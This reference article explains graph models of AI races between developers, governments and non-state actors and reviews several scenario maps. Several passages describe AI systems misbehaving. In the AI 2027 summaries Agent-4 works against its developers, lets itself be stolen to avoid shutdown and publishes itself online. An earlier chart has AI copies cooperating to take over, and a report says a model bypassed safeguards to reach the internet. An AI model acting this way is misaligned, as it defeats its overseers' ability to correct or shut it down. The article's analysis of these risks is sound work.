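# Graph models of AI races among developers, governments and non-state actors

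## What is a graph model of an AI race?

A graph model of an AI race shows the situations that competition over advanced AI could produce and the decisions that lead from one situation to the next. Each situation is a node, and each decision is an arrow between two nodes. Analysts can use the graph to work out who has the power to move the world from one situation to another, and which situations rivals would reach and stay in if each followed its own interests. There is no standard model. Researchers in conflict analysis, game theory, risk analysis and scenario writing, as well as designers of war games, have each built parts of one. Many of them never drew their work as a graph, though a reader can redraw it as one.

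Actors in an AI race compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all such work. Those who want to race hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count an actor as racing when its decisions about AI are mainly meant to get it to AGI faster than others. Here, a race is a situation in which at least two actors speed up AI development because they fear another will get there first.

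AI in late 2026 is capable enough to make this a practical worry. Developers use their newest models in the research behind the next ones. In September American researchers used AI to expose a flaw in WeChat, an app with more than 800 million users. The same month Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress since about the summer had been so fast that developers had to slow down. On 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its competitor OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

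Governments have been less willing. The Speaker of the US House warned that hurried regulation would lose the race to China, and a China scholar said Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American bid for dominance (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). The two countries did agree in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and in November their presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The US Treasury Secretary, who announced the November agreement, said it would not change the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement (VOA, 2026, *US, China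 leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

### States, moves and paths

A state is one possible condition of the world, drawn as a node. The word never means a country here. A move is a decision or event that takes the world from one state to another, and a path is a sequence of moves. An end state is a state with no moves out of it, such as human extinction or one actor's permanent dominance.

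*Categorical Approach to Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2023) defines a graph model as a set of decision-makers, a set of states, the moves that each decision-maker controls, and each decision-maker's preferences among the states. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) gives a small example. Two nations, A and B, each either escalate or de-escalate, which makes four states. Either nation can change its own posture and change it back, so the graph contains cycles, which are paths that return to where they began. Once both have escalated, either can also start a nuclear exchange. This fifth state is an end state because no move leads out of it.

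Game theorists often draw a tree instead, in which every history has its own branch and branches never join. Without the nuclear exchange, each of the four remaining states has two possible moves, one for each nation. Ten moves can therefore happen in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways, and a tree needs a branch for each. In the graph, all 1,024 histories that start with both nations de-escalated end in one of two states, with both nations de-escalated or both escalated.

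Letting different histories lead to the same state keeps the graph smaller, but the analyst then has to treat those histories alike from that point on. If a nation that has been betrayed would behave differently afterwards, the analyst has to split the node and add a separate state for "de-escalated after a betrayal".

### Other diagrams with the same name

Two other kinds of diagram used in work on AI races are also called graphs. One is the causal diagram, in which each node is a quantity and an arrow means that a change in one quantity raises or lowers another. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), for example, links a country's AI chips, electricity, water and skilled workers to its national power and to the power of its adversary. The arrows in a causal diagram don't represent decisions, and no node represents the current state of the world.

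In a graph model of an AI race, the nodes are the players. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on a graph whose links show who competes with whom. Each developer can follow safety precautions or ignore them. When a few developers have far more links than the rest, fewer developers end up ignoring safety than when all are equally connected.

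This reference is about graphs of states. It also uses causal diagrams and networks where they help to explain a move. For example, a causal diagram can show why a government runs short of the electricity it needs to keep racing, and a network can show which developers' choices spread.

### The actors and the dangers

Developers are the companies and laboratories that build frontier AI. They decide when to train a model, how long to test it, how well to guard it and whether to release it. Anthropic's delay was one such move. Lotz reports that the company will also try out another, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones.

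Governments can fund or restrict AI, cut off a rival's supplies, sabotage or attack the rival, or sign agreements. On 16 November, for instance, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

Non-state actors are groups outside both governments and the leading developers, such as criminals, terrorists and open-source communities. They control fewer arrows and mostly steal, publish or misuse what others have built. A rogue actor is a non-state actor or an isolated government willing to use AI for mass harm.

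A graph that includes decisions, instead of giving AI a fixed chance of disaster, assumes that the risk depends on what people choose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this view, saying that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Amodei heads an AI company and has an interest in believing this, but the main dangers of a race do depend on somebody's choices.

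The best-known risk of racing is that developers do less safety work in order to move faster. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), every company ends up investing less in safety than it would prefer, and none gains by it, because their relative positions stay much the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the speed of development, newer systems replace each generation twice as soon, so researchers have half as long to learn from systems at any given level. Less safety work makes developers more likely to lose control of a system whose goals differ from what they intended, which endangers even the winner.

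A race also gives rivals a reason to attack. A government that expects its opponent to gain a decisive strategic advantage may prefer to sabotage or bomb the opponent's data centres first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slower path to conflict, in which an AI race raises tension between countries until some event, perhaps unrelated to AI, sets off a war. The remedies for this are diplomatic, and better-built AI would do little to prevent such a war.

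The remaining danger is that AI systems spread to rogue actors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level stops a determined attack by a well-resourced government, and they put AI companies at level two or three. Developers can move up the scale. For example, Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any quick fix lasting a few months would reach the top levels.

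### A small example

The following graph is this reference's own illustration, with a layout borrowed from Kato's escalation example. Later sections return to it. There are two governments, Leader and Rival, and Leader has the better AI. Each can race or hold back, which gives four states: mutual restraint, Leader races alone, Rival races alone, and mutual race. The graph also has two end states: catastrophe (extinction, an AI takeover or a war on that scale) and safe settlement (a lasting arrangement under which nobody needs to race any more).

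| Arrow | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Mutual restraint ↔ Leader races alone | Leader |
| Mutual restraint ↔ Rival races alone | Rival |
| Leader races alone ↔ mutual race | Rival |
| Rival races alone ↔ mutual race | Leader |
| Leader races alone → mutual race | A spy or a non-state thief who passes Leader's model to Rival |
| Mutual restraint → safe settlement | Leader and Rival together |
| Any state with racing → catastrophe | Either government, by attacking; a rogue actor, by misusing AI; or nobody, if developers lose control |

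Two arrows run from "Leader races alone" to "mutual race". Kato's 2023 paper requires such parallel arrows to be kept separate, because the identity of the mover determines whose preferences count. This matters here because Rival may have decided to hold back, yet a criminal who steals Leader's model and sells it can still put Rival level with Leader. Treating the result as a mutual race is a simplification, since Rival could in principle leave the stolen model unused, but Leader would be unwise to count on that.

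No single arrow leads from the mutual race back to mutual restraint. One government has to slow down first, while the other is still racing.

The arrow to safe settlement requires both governments, though some would draw it differently. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risks very small. Lifland responds that the slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is likely necessary. The illustration is based on Lifland's view. It also has no arrow from mutual restraint to catastrophe, which makes restraint look safer than it is, and it treats each country's developers and government as a single actor. This last simplification is clearly false at times. For example, Anthropic delayed its model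 in the same month that the US president declared opposition to any global regulation of the technology.

### Why both governments end up racing

To predict which states the governments would move to, an analyst needs to know how each government ranks them. Suppose Leader most prefers racing alone, followed by mutual restraint, then a mutual race, and finally holding back while Rival races. Rival has the same ranking with the roles swapped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this ranking to represent the case for racing, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

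If both governments start in mutual restraint, Leader does better by speeding up, which moves them to "Leader races alone". Rival likes that state least of the four, so it speeds up too. If Rival speeds up first, Leader joins in, and the result is the same mutual race. Neither government then slows down, because doing so alone would lead to the state it likes least.

The mutual race is therefore the only Nash equilibrium among the four states, meaning the only state from which no actor can reach one it prefers by a single move of its own. Yet both governments would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. The arrow from mutual restraint to safe settlement does not change this, because neither government can take it alone. Kato analyses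 the same four-state graph and finds that mutual cooperation can also be stable, but only under rules by which actors consider how the other would reply to their next move.

Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore quoted by CBS News, says that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. That is a claim about how the two governments rank four outcomes, and the result depends on the ranking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing underrate its dangers, so they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This changes nothing in the graph, since 1 is still more than 0. Their case against racing must also rest on the claim that a government can influence whether its opponent races.

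The graph does change, though, if the mutual race is valued below 0. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than domination by a rival might value it that way, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside. A government in a mutual race would then gain by dropping out even if the other kept racing, and the Nash equilibria would be the two states in which one government races alone.

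With other rankings, the rivals may never settle. In Kato's escalation example, nation A likes mutual de-escalation best but would escalate if B did. Nation B would most like to escalate alone, but would rather back down than stay in mutual escalation. If each nation makes any single move that improves its position, B escalates, A follows, B backs down, A backs down too, and B has reason to start again. Each cycle passes through mutual escalation, which is one move from a nuclear exchange that both nations rank last. Neither would start the exchange on purpose if it foresaw the result, but an accident or misjudgement could. To estimate the danger of repeatedly passing through such a state, an analyst needs transition probabilities, the chances that the world moves from one given state to another within a set time.

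## How do analysts decide which states and moves to draw?

The Leader and Rival example has four states, apart from its end states, because it has two governments with two choices each. If an analyst also wants to show how far ahead Leader is, whether an agreement exists and who has access to the best models, the number of candidate states soon reaches the hundreds. Some are impossible, and many hardly differ. Analysts often shorten the list with general morphological analysis, a method for working through combinations systematically.

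### Listing combinations and striking some out

The steps, as Ritchey (2022) describes them in *General Morphological Analysis*, are to choose the dimensions of a problem, list the values that each dimension can take, form every combination with one value per dimension, and strike out the combinations that contradict themselves. Scenario writers then group what remains into a handful of scenarios. For an AI race, the dimensions might be these:

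| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Leader's conduct | Races; develops at a commercial pace; pauses |
| Rival's conduct | Races; develops at a commercial pace; pauses |
| Leader's technical lead | Wide; narrow; none |
| Agreement to slow down | None; informal; binding |
| Access to the best models | Their developers only; both governments; anyone |

Five dimensions with three values each give 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations. Most contradictions lie between two values, so the analyst can check pairs of values instead of whole combinations. The five dimensions form 10 pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 90 judgements in total. The saving grows with the size of the problem. A few hundred judgements are enough for 100,000 combinations, according to *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015).

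Suppose the analyst decides that Leader cannot be racing under a binding agreement to slow down. The other three dimensions can still take any value, so this judgement removes 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 combinations and leaves 216. The same judgement about Rival also rules out 27, but 9 of those are already gone, so 198 remain. If the analyst also decides that Leader cannot have a wide lead when anyone can use the best models, 176 remain. These three judgements remove more than a quarter of the list. Ritchey says a typical study removes 90% or even 99%.

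But the first two judgements were probably mistakes. A government can sign a binding agreement and race in secret, and anyone planning such an agreement needs to see that possibility on the graph. Ritchey distinguishes between logical contradictions, empirical judgements that something is very unlikely, and normative judgements that it is undesirable. Ruling out cheating is an empirical judgement that is easily mistaken for a logical one. Excluding states because they are undesirable would be worse here, since analysts draw the graph in large part to study the states nobody wants.

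The method also produces no arrows, because each judgement only covers whether two values can exist together. Ritchey notes that it involves no direction or causality. An analyst can get candidate arrows by joining combinations that differ in only one dimension, which gives each combination in the example at most ten neighbours. The analyst still has to work out who, if anyone, could make each change.

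### Two sets of AI futures

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies the method to advanced AI. It uses 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, the type of developer, the region where advanced AI first appears and the strength of international governance. The dimensions have a total of 46 values (47 in the paper's text), which makes 15,116,544 combinations. One dimension describes the race, and its values are cooperation, isolation, monopolisation and arms race.

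They then surveyed people from AI companies, universities, risk research groups, defence and intelligence, and online AI alignment forums. They received 79 surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on how much impact it would have, which many respondents found harder to judge. Respondents rated an arms race the most likely of the four race dynamics, at 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave it an impact of 0.86, almost as high as the 0.88 for a very fast jump in AI capability. Cooperation scored 0.37 for likelihood and 0.13 for impact. The four likelihoods add up to 2.16, so they cannot be the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

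Kilian and colleagues did not examine the 15 million combinations one by one. They averaged the scores of two values at a time, kept 1,120 pairs, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups with similar scores. Each group became the basis of a future:

- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, and advanced AI is more than 40 years away.
- **Accelerating Change:** blocs of countries compete while AI companies grow more powerful than governments.
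- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** general abilities emerge from many modest AI systems working together.
- **Emergence:** AI makes a sudden jump in a non-Western country during an arms race, within 20 years.

Values with similar scores don't necessarily belong together. The paper rates Emergence as the least likely of the four futures, but Emergence includes an arms race, which survey respondents thought was the most likely race dynamic. A graph built from these four futures would put the arms race on an unlikely branch, contrary to the respondents' judgement.

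The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, relied less on scores and more on discussion. Its *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Diplomacy, a major incident slows development. In Arms Race, state-backed projects compete. In Take-off, automated research leads to superintelligence.

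CFG started with 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. Its four published rules for excluding combinations leave 210. Staff then grouped these into about ten scenarios, based on which differences would matter to policymakers, and revised the drafts using comments from 20 outside experts.

CFG rules out an escalating US–China race unless AI can already speed up AI research at least threefold, because it thinks governments would not make AI a security priority before then. But governments race because they fear what a rival will have, so they could start before AI reaches that level.

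CFG also rules out any world without a multilateral agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors and the United States is less than a year ahead of China. It treats these two conditions as contradictory, but they are compatible if the leading developer is Chinese, because the United States is then behind China. Read literally, the rule excludes every world without a multilateral agreement in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year. Kilian and colleagues, using the same basic method, place the breakthrough in East or South Asia in their most dangerous future.

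CFG dropped ten factors as "upstream", meaning that they matter mostly by changing the chances of something else. They include weak security against the theft of AI models, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, and a public backlash against AI. Dropping them is reasonable when choosing scenarios, but some would be useful as arrows in a graph, where an event that changes other conditions is a move.

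CFG derived its own moves by writing the scenarios out year by year. Scenarios with the same early years share a text until an event separates them. In Plateau, a fictional company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. If it succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research collective removes the safeguards, and criminals use the result for hacking on a huge scale. In a graph, the second path is a chance event followed by a developer's move and then moves by non-state actors.

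The outside experts also changed the graph. CFG had assumed that a state-backed race would end in open conflict. After some experts suggested that the rivals might stay hostile but cautious for a long time, CFG gave Arms Race an ending of each kind. It did not assign likelihoods to the endings. CFG finished the text in April 2025, and in Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, which is the opposite of what happened.

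### Starting from the arrows

Other methods begin with causes. Gruetzemacher (2019) grouped several of them as "scenario mapping" in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*. In all of these, experts draw a network whose nodes are scenarios, events or technologies and whose arrows show what leads to what.

In scenario network mapping, about 20 people meet for several workshops and produce a map of 30 to 50 scenarios. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, prefer this technique for mapping routes to human-level AI, partly because participants can expand any node into a smaller network.

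A fuzzy cognitive map is smaller, usually with 8 to 18 nodes. Each node has a value between 0 and 1, and each arrow has a positive or negative weight, which is usually a guess. Suppose "Rival's progress" has the value 0.8 and an arrow with weight 0.5 runs from it to "Leader's fear". Rival's progress then adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to Leader's fear, which raises "Leader's spending". The analyst recalculates every node repeatedly until the values settle or begin to cycle.

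Gruetzemacher's own proposal, judgmental distillation mapping, adds dates. Experts forecast when the nearest technologies will arrive and judge which later technologies depend on them. A computer then draws arrival dates at random many times to estimate when the later technologies could follow. The method requires many experts and a lot of work. It is better at showing when a move becomes possible than who would make it, because the nodes are technologies rather than decisions.

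Several nodes in these networks can be true at once, so the networks are not yet graphs of states. For example, a theft, a treaty and a technical breakthrough might all have happened by 2028. A state of the world is the whole set of events that have happened so far. Thirty independent events give 2<sup>30</sup> possible sets, more than a billion. Arrows reduce that number when they mean that one event requires another. If each event after the first requires the one before it, only 31 sets are possible.

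Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use causal graphs to look for early warning signs. Experts name the milestones on the way to an important event and draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes easier. The experts then look for "canaries", which are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks that progress has to pass through.

As a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone took milestones towards human-level AI from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. One canary was flexible memory, the ability to store and reuse knowledge, which they thought would unlock continual learning among other things. As they point out, they drew all the arrows themselves, so the trial shows how the method works but is weak evidence about AI. Because a missing arrow can change which milestones count as canaries,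 they suggest marking uncertain arrows and accepting some false alarms. They also warn that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them faster.

The same search works on a graph of states. In the example of Leader and Rival, every path from mutual restraint to catastrophe first passes through a state in which one government races alone, so the warning sign is a government speeding up by itself. Waiting for a mutual race would be too late on some paths, because catastrophe can follow directly from one government racing alone.

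### Turning a feedback loop into moves

An AI race can leave a country short of electricity even though its government never chose that outcome. In Clancy and Naugle's causal diagram, a country that expands its AI needs more chips, power, water and skilled workers than it has. The shortage prompts investment, which adds capacity after a delay. If the capacity arrives in time, growth continues and creates the next shortage; otherwise, growth stalls. The delays differ between resources, so a country can have plenty of chips and no power to run them.

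In another loop, two countries each see the other's AI as a threat and expand their own, which makes each more threatening to the other. Either can also target the other's resources. As an example, Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

A graph of states shows this kind of gradual build-up badly. An arrow can show that a government may run short of electricity, but not the years of growth that lead to a shortage or the time it takes to build a new power station. The loop diagram shows the build-up, but it contains no alternative outcomes and doesn't show where a particular decision would leave the two countries.

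Clancy and Naugle divide the growth of a country's AI resources into four bands, in which the country has plentiful resources of its own, has reached its domestic limits, is drawing on foreign supplies, or needs more than it can get anywhere. An analyst can treat each band as a state and each crossing between bands as a move. The table also lists possible movers, which are not part of their model.

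| Move | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|
| Plentiful resources → domestic limits | Nobody decides it; demand outgrows supply |
| Domestic limits → plentiful resources | The government, by building capacity, after a delay |
| Domestic limits → foreign supplies | The government and a foreign supplier together |
| Foreign supplies → domestic limits | The supplier, by ending sales, or an adversary, by blocking them |
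| Foreign supplies → beyond reach | Nobody decides it; demand outgrows foreign supply as well |

The conversion loses information about delays. A government that has reached its domestic limits but has a power station nearly finished is in a much better position than one that has not started building, yet both are at the same node unless the analyst splits it. The conversion also can't add speeds that are missing from the original diagram. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their diagram into a simulation, so it doesn't show which shortage would stop a country first.

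### Missing states, rival graphs and coarse states

Analysts who form every combination won't miss one, but they can still overlook a whole dimension. If nobody thinks of theft, for example, none of the combinations will include a state in which a thief has the model. The usual remedy is to involve more people. CFG's 20 experts came from universities, civil society and government, and CFG left out people with direct ties to industry to keep the work independent of commercial interests. The drawback is that developers control many of the moves and know things about them that outsiders don't. War games can also reveal missing paths, because players sometimes do things that no analyst had listed.

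Involving more people also tends to bring more disagreement. In 2009, 13 researchers met to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that the group could agree on very little, and that each researcher tended to favour a route that fitted their own work. The group produced only a loose map of milestones. All 13 were chosen because they worked mainly on human-level AI, so a wider group might have disagreed even more.

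Cremer and Whittlestone would ask experts narrower questions. A machine learning researcher knows the limits of the methods they use, and a psychologist knows which human abilities machines seem to lack, but neither is an expert on the whole route to human-level AI. The experts can draw separate graphs and then merge them in a moderated discussion, voting where they can't agree. However, a vote can hide a serious disagreement. For a race between governments, it seems safer to keep a disputed arrow and mark it as disputed, since leaving out a real route to war is a worse mistake than including a false one.

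Coarse states are harder to avoid. CFG counts an AI safety agreement only if it is binding and at least 20 countries or regions join, including the United States, the EU and China. An agreement to stop racing between only the United States and China would therefore count as no agreement. Finer values would fix this, but giving each of nine dimensions three values instead of two raises the number of combinations from 512 to 19,683. The number of pairs to judge rises only from 144 to 324.

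CFG kept scenarios separate only where the difference would matter to a policymaker. The test for a graph should be stricter. Two situations can share a node only if the same actors have the same moves and the same reasons to take them. CFG counts American leads of two months and eleven months as narrow, but only the eleven-month lead would let the government pause for half a year and still be ahead.

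## What routes do existing maps of an AI race show?

In late 2022 a contributor to an online forum drew a chart of how the United States and China might compete over human-level AI. The chart is made of boxes and arrows, so it is already close to a graph of states. Later writers have mostly described one or two paths in much more detail.

### Three trajectories between two countries

The author kept the chart small by assuming a lot. Only two countries matter, and the United States has a lasting lead in chips and AI research. Each country sees the other's sole control of human-level AI as close to a threat to its survival. The AI arrives around 2036, and every important move falls between 2035 and 2037. The chart's main states are:

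- dominance, in which one country gets human-level AI first and is strong enough to decide how the world uses it
- joint control, in which the two countries develop it together
- two rival AI populations, in which each country runs a huge number of copies of its own AI and neither is clearly ahead
- major war, which badly damages at least one country's ability to continue
- successful alignment, in which the AI reliably pursues the goals people intended, even with a huge number of copies running

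If alignment fails, the AI copies may cooperate to take over from the people who run them. Dominance is not an end state in this chart, because the country in second place may still be trying to catch up.

All three trajectories begin with China threatening the United States over its AI programme and the United States ignoring the threat. China's next move decides which trajectory the world follows.

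If China backs down, the United States becomes dominant and can deploy its AI after hurried alignment work, delay deployment until that work is better, or invite China into joint control.

If China instead tries to steal the technology or quietly slow the American programme, the United States retaliates with similar restraint and fails to stop it. Both countries then deploy human-level AI, which leads to two rival populations.

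If China attacks, a general war follows. The winner may then deploy AI, or neither side may win and the war may freeze or flare up repeatedly. China may also destroy enough of the American lead to leave two rival populations.

Two of these trajectories can therefore reach the same node, one through theft and the other through war. The author points out that a war might also destroy data centres, laboratories and much of society's wealth. Governments would then have different moves available than after a theft, so the node needs to be split.

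The chart also has no arrow from two rival populations to joint control. The arrow was left out to make the chart easier to read, with no claim that the move was impossible. But anyone searching the graph for ways out of a race would conclude that equal rivals can't reach an agreement.

The author found no rigorous way to estimate probabilities, so the map doesn't include any. The missing branches were another obstacle, because the probabilities of all possible next events must add up to 1. An extra arrow for "anything else" would cover the missing branches, but it wouldn't provide a rigorous way to estimate the probabilities.

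Some of the assumptions now look outdated. In October 2022, public forecasts put general AI in 2042 or 2057, depending on the definition, so 2036 was an early date then, but it now looks late. The chart also has no developers. National security officials may set the priorities in each country, whereas in late 2026 American companies still decide for themselves when to train a new model.

The author also treated human-level AI as something a country reaches at a single moment, but acknowledged that progress might be more gradual. AI has overtaken people at some tasks well before others, so there may be no obvious moment for a rival to decide to attack. The assumption of an American lead has held up better, and most newer maps share it.

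### The vote in AI 2027

In the 2022 chart, the country that is behind makes the decisive move, whereas in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) the leader makes it. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor.

In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research into one project. In February 2027 its spies copy OpenBrain's latest model. The US president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. By August China is two months behind and would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

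In September, OpenBrain's researchers find inconclusive evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 at almost full speed, knowing that DeepCent is close behind.

The two endings of *AI 2027* split at this decision. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members could have reversed the result by switching their votes.

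When OpenBrain slows down, it replaces Agent-4 with a system that speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, so DeepCent catches up by December. To compensate, the president makes five other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's.

Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the governments choose none of them. The race continues until July 2028, when the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a settlement. The Chinese system secretly betrays its government, and an American-led world government eventually forms.

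The small graph of Leader and Rival can't show the committee's decision. Both governments are racing before and after the vote, so the two endings start from the same node, "mutual race". An analyst would have to split that node according to whether Leader can trust its own AI. In this scenario, that split matters more than whether Leader slows down, because it separates extinction from survival.

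The race ending has more support than the slowdown ending. The writers produced it first, working forward one period at a time without aiming at a particular result. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. About 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario, but the writers still describe it as one of many possible futures.

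### AI systems that make their own moves

Daniel Kokotajlo has since called it a flaw that Agent-4 gives up so easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, changes this. It also replaces the single leading company with three American developers about a month apart, because several companies were close to the front at the start of 2026. A diagram after each period shows the state of the race. In a graph, these diagrams would be the nodes, and the events between them would be the moves.

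This time Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy starts working with China's leading AI. After both countries stop running Agent-4, it publishes itself online and offers to help dozens of governments, and more than a dozen start using it. Iran then attacks an American developer's data centre in the United Arab Emirates to slow American progress. The scenario sets this attack in December 2027, 21 months after Iran's real attack on data centres there.

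Finally, the three leading AI systems agree to divide up space between them, and the governments sign an arms control treaty. They initially enforce it by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

Adding AI systems that act for themselves changes the graph more than adding companies does. A developer that shuts down a system can no longer be sure of reaching a state without it, because copies may be running elsewhere. Stealing a system may require its consent as well as the thief's skill.

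The scenario's author thinks that closer competition makes developers less willing to slow down but also leads them to release powerful systems sooner. In the scenario, one such release leads to four deaths in a hospital. Its developer then raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, and the government tightens its supervision. The author gives the extra pressure to race little weight, partly because of this effect and partly because OpenBrain devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027*. A developer that started with a third of its computing power devoted to safety would have much more to cut.

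Both scenarios have an ending in which AI systems negotiate a treaty, but this is weak evidence that a real race would end that way. The second scenario's treaty uses the same enforcement mechanism as the first, which its author adopted after two other endings ran into problems. Its author also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's war games.

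### A race with no cooperation

In late 2025, another group of researchers modelled what would happen if countries never cooperated to prevent dangerous AI. They assumed that access to the best AI outweighs every other factor. In their model, once AI does most AI research, the leader's systems improve fastest, so its lead keeps growing.

A race of this kind can end in three ways: the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, developers lose control of their AI, or a country that is behind starts a war before it is too late. War is more likely if rivals can see each other's progress clearly, because a government that knows it is losing has a reason to strike early. Advocates of treaties usually want more transparency so that each side can check that the other is complying, but without a treaty the same information could lead to war.

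Middle powers, the countries too small to compete with the United States or China, have poor prospects in the model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold parts of the chip supply chain, but the researchers expect the superpowers to replace these supplies within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be vague and could not be carried out in small steps.

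Many middle powers might therefore ally with a superpower and hope that it wins. For this to work, the ally has to get superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, nothing would protect the middle power from its ally.

Forethought, a research organisation, is more hopeful, suggesting that middle powers could keep some leverage by building what powerful AI needs, such as factories, robots, batteries and chips. The 2025 model may also undervalue delay because it rules out negotiation from the start. A few years without enough chips would give governments time to negotiate.

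### Four government responses and one plan

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares four responses to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants the world to halt frontier AI development. "Lock-in" here means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

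| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch: companies develop AI with little government control | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project: the US government races for superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage: rivals threaten to disrupt each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

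The team places today's world in Light-Touch and doesn't expect it to stay there, because governments will step in once private AI systems affect national security. If the United States responds with a national project, terrorists find it harder to get advanced AI, but the risks of war and lock-in rise. Rivals may start threatening sabotage under either Light-Touch or a national project. The world can reach a halt from any of these three responses.

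These ratings are the team's own judgements and favour the policy it already supported. The team also draws a rough tree of how one response could lead to another, but the tree assumes the world avoids catastrophe at each step. Someone using it as a graph of states would need to add arrows to catastrophe.

The executive summary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven things that a US National Project has to get right:

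- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any limits in hardware or software
- avoid building AI with the wrong goals
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent a power grab at home

If each of the seven steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole project would succeed with probability 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21%. The 80% is only an illustration, and the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a larger lead would make several of the steps easier.

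AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a way out of the race that the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, governments that take this route delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), said the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a path in which the United States and China declare their AI chips and pause the training of new models. After long negotiations they resume training, but developers must now publish their methods and give others access to their models. Researchers use the extra time, and increasingly capable AI, to work on alignment.

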